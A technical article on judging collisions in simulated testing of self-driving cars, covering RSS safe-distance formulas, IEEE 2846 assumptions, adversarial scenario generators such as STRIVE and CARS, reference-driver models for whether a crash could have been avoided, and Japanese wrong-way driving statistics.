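In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that turn the legal duty to drive with "reasonable care" into mathematics. RSS includes a formula that combines distance, speed, braking and reaction time. Under RSS, drivers prepare for a reasonable worst case, defined by a few numbers for how hard cars brake and accelerate and how long they take to react.

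### The safe following distance

Take two cars in one lane, with the ego behind the lead car. The formula needs four limits:

- ρ, the ego's response time
- a_max, the most the ego may accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking that the ego can be counted on for afterwards
- b_max, the hardest that the lead car brakes

In the worst case, the lead car brakes suddenly while the ego happens to be speeding up:

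1. The lead car brakes at b_max and stops after v_lead² / (2 b_max) metres.
2. The ego accelerates for ρ seconds. It covers v_ego ρ + ½ a_max ρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_ego + a_max ρ.
3. The ego brakes at b_min and needs another (v_ego + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) metres to stop.

The gap between the cars has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

d_min = v_ego ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_ego + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_lead² / (2 b_max)

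If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The gap runs from the ego's front bumper to the lead car's rear bumper.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the ego reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego doesn't accelerate first, the safe distance is 30 + 75 − 56 = 49 metres. If it may accelerate at 2 m/s² before it reacts, the safe distance grows to 60 metres.

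The proof of the formula requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. The gap is then smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped, so comparing stopping distances is enough. But an ego that brakes harder than the lead car may come closest while both are still moving. Suppose testers set b_max to 4 m/s², the limit in Feng and colleagues' traffic model. The lead car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the ego 105, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the ego is faster for the first three seconds, and the gap shrinks by 6 metres. Testers could easily run into this problem, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for robotic cars than for human drivers.

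### Cars that drive towards each other

When two cars approach each other, both have to stop, so their stopping distances add up. Let car 1 drive in the correct direction for its lane and car 2 in the wrong one, and write v₁′ and v₂′ for their speeds after they have accelerated for ρ seconds. The safe distance is

d_min = ρ (v₁ + v₁′) / 2 + v₁′² / (2 b_correct) + ρ (|v₂| + v₂′) / 2 + v₂′² / (2 b_min)

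Here b_correct is the braking that the rules require of car 1. It can be gentler than b_min, since it makes sense to require harder braking from the driver on the wrong side. If both cars start at 15 m/s, accelerate at 2 m/s² during a one-second response time, and then brake at 3 m/s² (car 1) and 6 m/s² (car 2), car 1 needs 64 metres to stop and car 2 needs 40, so the safe distance is 104 metres.

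This second formula also covers the reversing lead car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first assume that no car drives backwards, then drop that assumption because of cases like a car that reverses fast into a parking space and collides with the car behind. Common sense may well hold the reversing driver responsible there, even though the other car hit it from behind.

### Proper response and blame

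A gap below the safe distance isn't yet a crash, but it creates duties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call them the proper response:

- A car that follows another may accelerate by at most a_max during its response time. Then it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped while the gap is unsafe.
- The car in front must not brake harder than b_max.
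- Two cars that approach each other must both brake to a stop once the response time is over.

If the cars collide anyway, whichever of them failed to respond properly is responsible.

Suppose again that the ego stands 10 metres from a lead car that reverses towards it, accelerating at 2 m/s². Set the response time to one second, a_max to 2 m/s² and both braking limits to 6 m/s². The gap becomes unsafe after about 1.5 seconds, so the lead car has to start braking about 2.5 seconds into the run. Instead it keeps accelerating and hits the ego after 3.2 seconds. The lead car is responsible, because it failed to brake and the ego did nothing wrong by standing still. A tester who counts only crashes the ego is responsible for can discard this one without a special rule against reversing.

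If every car responds properly, no car hits another. The proof covers one pair of cars at a time. The cars start at a safe distance, which must become unsafe before they can touch. At that moment, the gap is still just long enough for the worst case, and the proper response keeps both cars within the limits that case assumes. The ego therefore either regains a safe distance or stops in time, and it doesn't set off again until the gap is safe. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for moving systems, to check the car-following part of the model.

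When there are several cars around it, the ego computes the acceleration limit each one sets and obeys the strictest. This works because the duties don't conflict. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, a driver between two cars might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

RSS supplies the controller that makes a car-following test realizable. If every run starts at a safe distance and the lead car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max, an ego car that follows the RSS rules never hits the lead car, so any collision is the ego car's fault.

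Judging a cut-in also requires a safe sideways distance. Two cars can only collide if they are too close both along the road and across it, and the distance that became unsafe last determines what each car must do. If a car drives slightly ahead in the next lane and moves over, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so that car has to stop moving over. A driver might pull in 20 metres ahead of the ego at 30 m/s and then brake for a deer. With equal brakes and a one-second response time, the safe distance is at least 30 metres, so the driver should not have pulled in, and a crash doesn't count against the ego if it responded properly.

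Another rule requires the ego to avoid a crash when another driver fails to respond properly, provided it can do so without causing a different crash. To check this, the ego predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration and looks for a manoeuvre that restores a safe distance while respecting its duties towards everyone else. This rule matters in adversarial testing, where the adversary is often reckless, because the ego can still be at fault in a crash that the adversary caused.

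### A failing start that may or may not reveal a bug

In Qin and colleagues' car-following test, the adversary made the ego fail when, for example, both cars started at 12 m/s, 15 metres apart. The specification requires at least 4.7 metres between the front bumpers, so the gap can shrink by 10.3 metres before the ego violates it.

Suppose the lead car brakes immediately at 8 m/s² and stops after 12² / (2 × 8) = 9 metres. An ego that brakes equally hard also needs 9 metres, so it loses only the distance it covers before it brakes. If it doesn't accelerate first, it passes when

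12 ρ ≤ 10.3, so ρ ≤ 0.86 s

If the ego can be counted on for only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, it needs 18 metres to brake, 9 more than the lead car. It passes when

9 + 12 ρ ≤ 10.3, so ρ ≤ 0.11 s

The table gives the longest response time with which the ego can still pass, for these and two other pairs of limits:

| Lead car brakes at | Ego brakes at | Ego doesn't accelerate first | Ego accelerates at 2 m/s² first |
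|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.86 s | 0.65 s |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 0.61 s | 0.44 s |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0.11 s | 0.07 s |
| 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0.56 s | 0.36 s |

An ego car that needs half a second to react and doesn't accelerate first can pass the test under the limits in the first row, so a crash is a bug. Under the limits in the third row, no controller for that car can pass, so the same crash is a trivial failure. Qin and colleagues limit the lead car's speed but state no braking limit for either car, so readers can't tell which row applies.

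This calculation assumes that the lead car brakes at the very start. If it first drives steadily for a while, the cruise controller brings the ego too close to it. At equal speeds the controller's command is K_p (d − 4.7), which stays positive until the distance has shrunk to 4.7 metres, when only 16 centimetres separate the cars. The controller's target is therefore the same as the specification's limit. At 12 m/s the ego travels 1.2 metres during a response time of a tenth of a second, so no realistic brakes would prevent a collision if the lead car then braked hard.

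RSS would let a tester sort the failed runs by whether the ego was at fault. If the cars began at a safe distance and the ego closed in without braking in time, the ego is at fault. If they began too close and the ego braked as hard as RSS requires, neither car broke a rule, and the tester should change the starting position.

### Steering the search towards the ego's mistakes

The same rules can guide a search for crashes. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used them to improve adaptive stress testing, which rewards the adversary for probable crashes regardless of who caused them. The original method tended to find crashes that the car couldn't avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and it kept finding the same ones.

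They reused Koren and colleagues' crosswalk test with a single pedestrian. At every time step, a checker compares the ego's behaviour with the RSS rules for driving along the road and moving sideways. It then computes f_imp, the share of steps at which the ego behaved improperly. The new reward differs from the old one in two ways:

- A collision counts as a failure of the ego only if f_imp exceeds a chosen threshold.
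- For runs without such a failure, the final penalty depends on f_imp instead of the distance to the pedestrian.

The second change is meant to draw the search towards improper driving, on the assumption that a car that misbehaves more often is closer to a crash. The printed penalty is −α − β f_imp, with α and β positive, so it grows as the ego misbehaves more. The sign is probably a misprint, but using the formula as printed would steer the search away from improper driving.

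Corso and colleagues trained one adversary with each reward, sampled 1,000 sequences of actions and recorded those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the most common type of crash was not the car's fault, and far fewer crashes were its fault. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps.

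The new reward counts only crashes that involve improper driving, so it is unsurprising that every crash found was of that kind. The more useful result is that the search still found such crashes, and that they look different from those found by the original method. In an example from the original method, the car slows down and the pedestrian walks into its side. In an example from the RSS version, the pedestrian walks out in front of the car and the car doesn't stop.

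Corso and colleagues say that the car is clearly to blame for the second crash, but they also trace it to sensor noise, which the search program controls. If the noise were large enough to hide the pedestrian from any software, no controller could have stopped, and the crash would be as trivial as the first. Testers therefore need to limit sensor error as well as braking and acceleration.

A separate experiment dealt with repetition. Two cars approached the crosswalk one behind the other, at 11.1 and 12.5 m/s, while two pedestrians started to cross from opposite sides. The program got a higher reward for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. A failure here meant coming within half a metre, and each method returned 25:

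| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

In the original method's failures, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it. With the new reward, the method also found cases where the first car braked too little and cases where the second car followed too closely. But this reward did not use RSS, and pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

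Corso and colleagues also chose the RSS limits to suit their simulator. The response time was zero because the simulated car had no delay, and both b_min and b_max were 0.7 g, or about 6.9 m/s². For a car at 11 m/s and a pedestrian crossing its path, these limits give a safe distance of about 9 metres. A response time of one second would raise it to about 22 metres. For two cars at the same speed, a zero response time and equal braking give a safe distance of zero, so a checker with these limits would treat any gap between them as safe. They warn industrial users to choose the limits with care because they affect which failures the search finds.

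### What IEEE 2846 requires

In April 2022 the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes technical standards, issued a standard for such limits, IEEE 2846-2022. It sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build any model of safe driving, but doesn't require them to use RSS. The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022), a presentation of the near-final draft, defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

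The presentation goes through seven driving situations. These are some of the limits it lists:

| Situation | What developers must assume a limit for |
|---|---|
| Ego drives behind another road user | how hard that road user brakes |
| Another road user follows the ego | the follower's acceleration, least braking and response time |
| Ego drives beside another road user | sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
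| A pedestrian crosses the road | the pedestrian's speed and response time |

Foreseeable behaviour can be unlawful. The pedestrian may be crossing on red, and another car may run a red light at an intersection. A tester who allows only lawful behaviour would exclude both cases.

An annex applies the limits to simulated testing. Testers pick one of the situations, decide which quantities may vary, and restrict each to a valid and physically possible range. The search program then looks for failures only within those ranges. The ranges are the kind of environment assumption that the car-following test lacked.

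However, the standard doesn't set the values. It represents the lead car's braking only by a symbol, β_max, and each developer has to choose a number. It also doesn't define what counts as a pass or a fail in any situation. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard, it doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety. It therefore wouldn't help a tester judge the sensor-noise crash that Corso and colleagues found.

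According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the group has since extended the standard with an amendment, 2846a, that covers additional situations and road users. Its approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the group expected to issue the formal version that summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025. It describes approaches for identifying the missing values in a given situation, updating them as the situation develops, and validating them through the output of the driving model.

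### Who chooses the limits

Developers can pass almost any test if they choose the limits. If they set b_max low enough, every crash into the back of a hard-braking car counts as the other driver's fault. The choice also can't be purely technical. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as a logic of obligations and permissions, points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

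Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the limits involve a trade-off. A high b_max makes the assumptions more realistic, because fewer drivers exceed it, but it makes the ego drive more cautiously. With no limit, the ego must treat every car ahead as stationary. In the example at 30 m/s, that raises the safe distance from 49 to 105 metres, which would disrupt normal traffic. They therefore want regulators to set the values, much like speed limits.

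By January 2022 regulators had set few such assumptions, and IEEE's presentation reports only two. German rules allow developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that figure for the lead car and 8 m/s² for the ego, the longest response time at the 12 m/s start falls from 0.86 to 0.71 seconds. The other assumption comes from a United Nations rule for automatic lane keeping, which classes braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. It applies to the automated car's own braking, so it sets no limit on how hard the car ahead might brake.

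Measurements can narrow the choice but not settle it. The IEEE group reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. In the results it presented, average walking speeds are mostly between 1.5 and 2 m/s, but the highest values for people crossing outside the rules are 4.6 and 12.4 m/s. The fastest sprinter on record had a top speed of about 12.4 m/s. A car designed to allow for that speed everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every pavement, while a limit of 2 m/s would exclude joggers.

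The IEEE group that writes this guidance is made up of companies. In May 2026 its eight voting members included Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attended as observers. These companies know a lot about traffic, but several also develop the cars that will be judged against the limits.

The limits do decide many verdicts, but any tester who calls a crash avoidable has to assume something about brakes and reaction times, and RSS at least makes those assumptions explicit. Testers can also report where the verdict changes. "The ego crashed, and any car with these brakes and a response time below 0.86 seconds would have passed the test" is more useful than "fault" or "no fault", and readers who prefer a different limit can redo the calculation.

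Developers can measure some limits on their own car, such as its braking on a wet road, but the response time ρ needs more care. Suppose the software takes a full second to react at the 12 m/s start. If the tester sets ρ to one second, no controller could have passed, even braking at 8 m/s², so the crash seems to be nobody's fault. But if slow code causes most of that delay, engineers can fix it, and the tester should set ρ to the delay that a well-written program would have on the same hardware.

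## Checking whether a crash could have been avoided

Testers can also let the search program find whatever crashes it can, then sort them by whether they were avoidable. For each crash, they replay the encounter with everyone else moving as recorded but the ego responding differently. If the new response prevents the crash, the crash was avoidable. Unlike RSS, which checks whether the ego followed certain rules, a replay shows what would have happened if the ego had driven differently.

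Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the standard used to judge the ego vehicle. Some researchers call a crash avoidable if any manoeuvre the car could physically have carried out would have prevented it. Others use a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human who needs time to react. If that driver would also have crashed, they don't count the crash as a failure of the ego vehicle.

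### Was there any way out?

Roboticists call a situation an inevitable collision state if every manoeuvre the robot can still make ends in a collision. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at no more than 6 m/s² and has no room to steer is in such a state once it is less than about 19 metres from a stopped truck.

Every crash passes through such states just before the impact, and almost every crash could have been avoided if the ego had never started driving. Testers therefore have to choose how long before the impact to check whether the ego could still have avoided it. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety* uses two seconds. Its program makes other road users close in on the ego for a fixed time, and it generates about 240 scenarios an hour, with up to 80 accidents. An ideal driving system that acted two seconds before the collision could have avoided more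 than 90% of these accidents.

That is a demanding standard, because an ideal system reacts instantly. An ego approaching a stationary obstacle at a constant speed of v m/s is 2v metres away two seconds before impact. If it brakes instantly at 6 m/s², it can stop from speeds below 24 m/s. If it needs one second to react before braking, it can stop only from speeds below 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h.

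Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, also look at the last two seconds, but they use a rule of thumb instead of searching for a manoeuvre. They call a crash avoidable if at least one of these conditions holds at any moment they sample:

- the ego has at least 5 metres of free space to one side
- the free road ahead is longer than v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

Their generator uses two language models. One writes manoeuvres for two cars that drive near the ego on a simulated highway, and a more capable one gives it new instructions when the search stalls. Ghazal and colleagues compared it with PAFOT, which evolves manoeuvres with a genetic algorithm, and ChatScene, in which a language model works without feedback from the simulator. The table gives the percentage of crashes that passed the avoidability test:

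| Generator | Ego drives at up to 60 mph | Ego drives at up to 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 23.6 | 78.7 |
| PAFOT | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8 | 80.3 |

Slowing the ego by a fifth doubled the rate for Teach-to-Crash and more than tripled it for ChatScene. The fixed two-second window may explain part of this. At 60 mph, the ego covers 54 metres in that time, but the formula gives a stopping distance of 57 metres, so it can't stop in time for a stationary obstacle. At 48 mph, it covers 43 metres and needs 37 to stop. But PAFOT's rate hardly changed, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

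The test can wrongly count a crash as avoidable because there was free space ahead or to the side. The formula requires only 1.5 metres of free road for a stationary ego. If the ego has stopped 2 metres behind the car ahead and the driver with the phone rolls into the back of it, the crash counts as avoidable unless the tester excludes hits from behind. The test also counts free space to the side in the last tenth of a second, although a car accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² takes more than a second to move 2 metres.

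The opposite error occurs when the ego follows a moving car. If both cars are driving at 60 mph, 30 metres apart with no free lane, and the lead car brakes hard, the ego can avoid a crash by braking equally hard within a second. But the test labels a crash unavoidable because the gap is less than 57 metres. Ghazal and colleagues say they chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence of a flaw that engineers could correct.

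### Searching for an escape

Testers can make a stronger case that a crash was avoidable if they produce a run without it. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini, Ali and colleagues, 2020) defines a crash as avoidable if the same driving software avoids it with different settings, such as other weights in its path planner. Doubling K_d in the cruise controller is a change of this kind.

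Calò and colleagues compared two ways of searching for avoidable crashes. The sequential method first finds a crash and then looks for a configuration that avoids it. The combined method searches for both at once. The combined method found more avoidable crashes, including some where the sequential method found none. They explain that the sequential method's first search may find crashes so severe that no configuration can avoid them.

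The combined method also gives engineers a possible repair, though it may be a poor one because weights that prevent one crash may not prevent any others. The researchers therefore then searched for weights that prevent several crashes at once while staying close to the original settings. Finding such weights would be a stronger result, since one version of the software would have to handle several encounters.

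STRIVE (Rempe and colleagues, 2022) generates crashes from recorded traffic scenes. Using a neural network that has learned how traffic moves, it adjusts the other cars' motion until the planner crashes the car being tested. It then searches for a way to drive that car through the same scene without a crash. If it finds none, the scene is of little use for improving the planner. A²CoST, a testbench by Wang and colleagues (2023) that uses a logic-programming solver, also pairs a collision with a way to avoid it.

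If a search finds a way to avoid the crash, then the crash was avoidable, provided that the other road users would have moved as they did in the recording. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the crash was unavoidable, because the program may have missed a solution. Calò and colleagues' method changes only the software's settings, so it can also fail when avoiding the crash would have required different software.

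### An expert who knows the future

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) train driving software on dangerous scenarios. They check whether a crash can be avoided because software learns as little from an unavoidable crash as the agent did from a walled-off maze. They call a scenario solvable if at least one policy gets through it safely. No program can try every policy, so they have a single expert drive the scenario.

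The expert has access to the exact positions of every other car over the next steps, and it predicts its own path. If it predicts a collision in front or at the side, it brakes. If a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it speeds up. It steers only to follow its lane. A scenario passes if the expert completes at least 85% of its route without a collision, so staying parked doesn't count as avoiding the crash.

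The generator proposed roughly 15,000 paths for other cars in Waymo's recorded scenes, and the expert failed on 606 (about 4%). Mei and colleagues then trained the generator to favor paths that the expert could handle, and failures fell to 20. The scenarios remained about as dangerous as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds.

Training on the solvable scenarios seems to have helped a little. The resulting software crashed in 14.8% of normal scenarios and 33.3% of adversarial ones, compared with 16.0% and 35.8% for software trained against an unrestricted adversary. These differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs. The crash rate in normal scenarios also fell below 16% sooner, after about 693,000 training steps instead of 950,000.

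Because the expert has foresight, this tests only whether a crash was avoidable in hindsight, the weaker condition that the pedestrian behind the branch satisfies. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the expert may brake before the pedestrian comes into view, and the scenario then counts as solvable even though a car that relies on its sensors would have crashed. But the expert never leaves its lane, so it can also fail where an ordinary driver would have steered around the danger.

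### The careful and competent driver

Regulators need a standard that real cars can meet. UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The two conditions exclude different crashes. A crash caused by a piece of an aircraft falling onto the motorway isn't reasonably foreseeable. If a much slower car pulls in 5 metres ahead, the crash is foreseeable, because drivers do such things, but not preventable. If the same car pulls in 50 metres ahead, a crash is both foreseeable and preventable, so the automated car must avoid it.

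Under the regulation, a crash is preventable if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. This driver pays attention and knows how to brake, but has human reflexes. The description contains no numbers, so testers need a model that supplies them. Xiao and colleagues mainly use the Fuzzy Safety Model, which the regulation prescribes, and check its results against a Japanese model of a careful driver and a model of a driver who follows RSS.

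### How the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes

The Fuzzy Safety Model computes two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score measures whether the ego could stop if the other car braked hard. It depends on two distances:

d_safe = 0.75 v_ego + v_ego² / (2 × 4) − v_other² / (2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75 v_ego + v_ego² / (2 × 6) − v_other² / (2 × 7)

Like the RSS formula, these formulas compare stopping distances. Both use a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and have the other car brake at 7 m/s². For d_safe, the ego brakes comfortably at 4 m/s². For d_unsafe, it brakes as hard as it can, at 6 m/s². The model subtracts a 2-metre reserve from the gap between the cars. The score is 0 if the result is d_safe or more, 1 if it is d_unsafe or less, and changes linearly in between.

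The critical score measures whether a crash is imminent even if the other car just keeps its speed. The model computes it only when the ego is faster. If the ego is closing in at c metres per second without accelerating or braking, the distances are

d_safe = 0.75 c + c² / (2 × 4) and d_unsafe = 0.75 c + c² / (2 × 6)

This time the model compares them with the full gap. It then sets the braking as follows:

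- If the critical score is above 0, brake at 4 + 2 × (critical score) m/s².
- Otherwise, brake at 4 × (proactive score) m/s².

The brakes come on 0.75 seconds later and build up at 12.65 m/s³, so full braking takes about another half a second. The model is "fuzzy" because its response is graded instead of switching from no braking to full braking. Here are its first commands when the ego drives at 30 m/s and another car pulls in ahead:

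| The other car pulls in | Proactive score | Critical score | Braking command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 m ahead at 28 m/s | 0.51 | 0 | 2.0 m/s² |
| 25 m ahead at 20 m/s | 1 | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 18 m ahead at 20 m/s | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 m/s² |
| 15 m ahead at 20 m/s | 1 | 1 | 6.0 m/s² |

The model updates the command as the gap changes. When the other car is 10 m/s slower, the reference driver needs a gap of about 18 metres to slow to that car's speed, even with full braking. The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before the brakes come on. A crash therefore counts against the ego if the car pulls in 25 metres ahead, but not if it pulls in 15 metres ahead.

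An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² could do better than this driver. It needs only a little over 8 metres, not counting the time braking force takes to build up. A crash after a cut-in at 12 metres is therefore physically avoidable but not attributable. An engineer would still want to know about it, even if a regulator would accept it.

Before computing any scores, the model checks whether the other car is a threat. The car must be ahead of the ego, slower than it and moving sideways towards it, and must be about to reach the ego's path before the ego has passed. If any of these conditions fails, the reference driver doesn't brake. The check, as Xiao and colleagues published it, would make this driver ignore a car that brakes straight ahead in the same lane, because that car isn't moving sideways. Their software presumably handles that case separately. If it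 doesn't, the reference driver fails to prevent some easily avoidable crashes, and the ego gets too little blame.

### Attributable crashes in CARS

Xiao and colleagues use these reference drivers to judge the crashes that their generator, CARS, produces. Let T be the recorded trajectory of the adversary. Their attribution formula is

attributable(T) = 1 if crash(ego, T) = 1 and crash(reference driver, T) = 0, otherwise 0

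CARS picks one nearby car as the adversary and switches to another if the other car has looked more dangerous for five steps in a row. A neural network trained on recorded traffic proposes the adversary's moves, and reinforcement learning then adapts the network to cause crashes. The main experiment uses nuScenes, a collection of city driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

The table compares CARS with three other generators and with a simplified version of itself, whose network has a less flexible output. The number of crashes follows from the published counts and percentages. The next three columns give the percentage of crashes that each reference driver avoids, and the last gives the average share of time steps in which the adversary exceeds limits on acceleration or jerk:

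| Generator | Crashes | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS | Over the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 411 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 36.4 |
| SafeSim | about 29 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 |
| Bezier-CAT | about 573 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 | 73.1 |
| CARS, simplified | about 62 | 45.2 | 35.5 | 53.2 | 27.4 |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 0.04 |

CARS does far better than the other generators on this measure, but it was built for it. The others are designed to produce collisions, and STRIVE's definition of an avoidable crash includes escapes that a driver who can only brake might not manage. The figure for SafeSim is also uncertain. With 13 attributable crashes out of about 29, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%.

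A generator with a low percentage can still be useful, since testers can run the same check on its crashes and keep the attributable ones. Bezier-CAT produced 121 attributable crashes, although only a fifth of its crashes passed the check. The better argument for CARS is that its adversary moves like a real car. If testers also require that the adversary never exceed the limits, CARS still has 352 attributable crashes, while STRIVE has 3 and SafeSim and Bezier-CAT have none.

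### Is attribution part of the training?

Xiao and colleagues present attribution as part of the objective CARS optimises, but the reward they publish doesn't include it. The adversary earns points for closing in on the ego vehicle along the road and sideways, gets a bonus for a collision, and loses points for taking time. The program uses the reference driver only afterwards, when it replays the crashes. The adversary therefore gets the same bonus whether or not the crash was avoidable.

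So the high rate must have another cause, probably that the adversary drives smoothly. Its acceleration peaks at 2.3 m/s² on average, compared with 6.1 for STRIVE and 6.6 for SafeSim, so the danger tends to develop slowly enough for a driver to react. The simplified version's results fit this explanation, since its adversary accelerates harder, at 3.8 m/s², and only half as many of its crashes are attributable. Adding attribution to the reward might raise the rate further, but the adversary could then learn to exploit quirks of the reference driver.

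The rate also depends on the ego. If the ego avoids every crash that the reference driver avoids, its attribution rate is zero against every generator. The 88.7% may therefore reflect the tested planner as much as CARS. In more than a third of the attributable crashes, the Fuzzy Safety Model rated the danger as easy, meaning comfortable braking would have been enough. Xiao and colleagues tested two other planners and got rates of 87.8% and 86.0%. All three planners use diffusion models, a type of neural network, and a commercial robotaxi's software might produce quite different results.

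### When the reference drivers disagree

All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the 408 crashes, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, or about 98 crashes, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on which model the tester chooses. The Japanese driver had the smallest average minimum distance in the replays, at 0.8 metres, compared with 3.3 metres for the Fuzzy Safety Model and 4.4 metres for RSS. Testers who choose a more cautious reference driver will count more crashes against the ego.

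As with the RSS limits, companies have an incentive to choose a convenient model. Testers can limit this problem by reporting the results from every model, as Xiao and colleagues do. Engineers might start with the crashes that every reference driver avoided, then move on to those that only some avoided.

The drop is larger when the roads change. Xiao and colleagues used the same adversary, without retraining it, on Chinese highways and at a German roundabout. Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, 76.4% of the highway crashes and 57.5% of the roundabout crashes were attributable. For the roundabout, the figure was 52.0% under the Japanese model and 70.7% under RSS.

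The figures at the roundabout may be low because the adversary causes more crashes there that nobody could avoid. Another possible reason is that the reference drivers can't steer. Braking is less useful against a car that comes from the side, and a driver who brakes may even stop in its path. Nearly 400 of the roughly 930 roundabout crashes fall outside the main criterion, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them a driver could have avoided by steering.

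Tests with pedestrians and cyclists would need other reference drivers, since these experiments include only vehicles. CARS also steers only one adversary at a time, so the results don't cover cases where several cars box in the ego vehicle.

### What a fixed replay leaves out

The reference driver in the replay follows the ego's recorded path and can only reduce its recorded speed. If the ego veers into the next lane just in front of a faster car, the reference driver does too, and braking makes the crash worse. The method then counts the crash as unpreventable, even though a careful driver would have stayed in lane. It can therefore miss faults in the ego's steering.

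Xiao and colleagues turn this restriction into an argument that 88.7% is a lower bound:

share avoided by the Fuzzy Safety Model ≤ share avoidable by braking ≤ share avoidable by any manoeuvre

If a reference driver avoids the crash by braking alone, the crash was avoidable, and allowing the driver to steer can only add ways to avoid it. This holds only if the adversary sticks to its recorded trajectory. During the search, the adversary reacted to the ego, but in the replay it heads for where the ego was then.

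The replay can make the reference driver look more skilful than it is. Suppose the adversary and the ego cross at right angles, each at 10 m/s. Each car is 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, so it occupies the crossing area for 0.65 seconds. If the reference driver arrives 1.3 seconds later than the ego did, the adversary has already left the crossing area. A driver who was delayed just as long by slowing down to read a street sign would also have avoided the crash. The replay therefore shows that the crash was avoidable, but not that careful driving avoided it.

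Testers could measure this effect with a placebo driver that slows down at random moments, regardless of traffic. If the placebo avoids 60% of the crashes and the reference driver avoids 89%, only the difference is evidence that attentive driving helps. Xiao and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The reference drivers still hit more than nine in ten of STRIVE's adversaries, which suggests that a change in timing isn't always enough to avoid a crash.

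The other road users also can't react, which may distort the result in the opposite direction. If the reference driver brakes earlier than the ego did, a real driver behind would usually slow down too, but a car on a fixed trajectory keeps coming. If the program counts the resulting collision, the reference driver fails the check and the ego isn't blamed for the original crash. If the program ignores the collision, the reference driver may pass the check by braking in a way that would have caused a pile-up in dense traffic.

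The reference driver avoids the worst form of hindsight because the Fuzzy Safety Model uses only the current distances, speeds and accelerations, whereas Mei and colleagues' expert has information about what will happen next. The model also applies the same rules to every encounter, so if it avoids every crash in a library, a single controller can avoid them all.

Even so, the library contains only trajectories aimed at the ego. An adversary that could see the reference driver might adjust its timing and hit that driver too, in which case testers still would not know whether the test is winnable. They can check this by letting the adversary react during the replay and by training it further against the reference driver. If it still fails to hit that driver after long training, a careful driver can probably survive the test. If it succeeds, the original crash may still be the ego's fault,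 because the adversary's changed driving has created a new encounter.

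## When real road users break the assumptions

Every restriction on the adversary leaves out something that people do on real roads. Drivers reverse on highways, drive on the wrong side and run red lights. If a test forbids all of this, the ego may pass despite having a fault that appears only when somebody breaks a rule.

### How often people drive the wrong way

Some drivers reverse down highways. *分析データ集*, a data collection from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), lists 53 such cases on expressways between 2015 and 2018, counting only those that ended in a crash or with someone stopping the driver. On average, the cars reversed for half a kilometre. In 41 cases, the driver knew from the start that this was the wrong way. The ministry's example is a driver who misses an exit and backs up to it.

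The ministry counted 915 wrong-way cases in those four years, so reversing accounts for only a small share of wrong-way driving. A later MLIT report, *高速道路の逆走発生状況*, records 220 cases in 2024. Fifty of them ended in a crash, and 14 of those crashes injured or killed someone. That is only 0.3% of the expressway crashes with casualties that year, but 10% of wrong-way crashes since 2011 have been fatal, compared with 0.26% of all expressway crashes. *Characteristics of and Current Countermeasures against Wrong-Way Driving on Japanese Expressways* (Sakamoto, Iida and colleagues, 2025) reports no decrease in wrong-way cases, or in the estimated number that nobody stopped.

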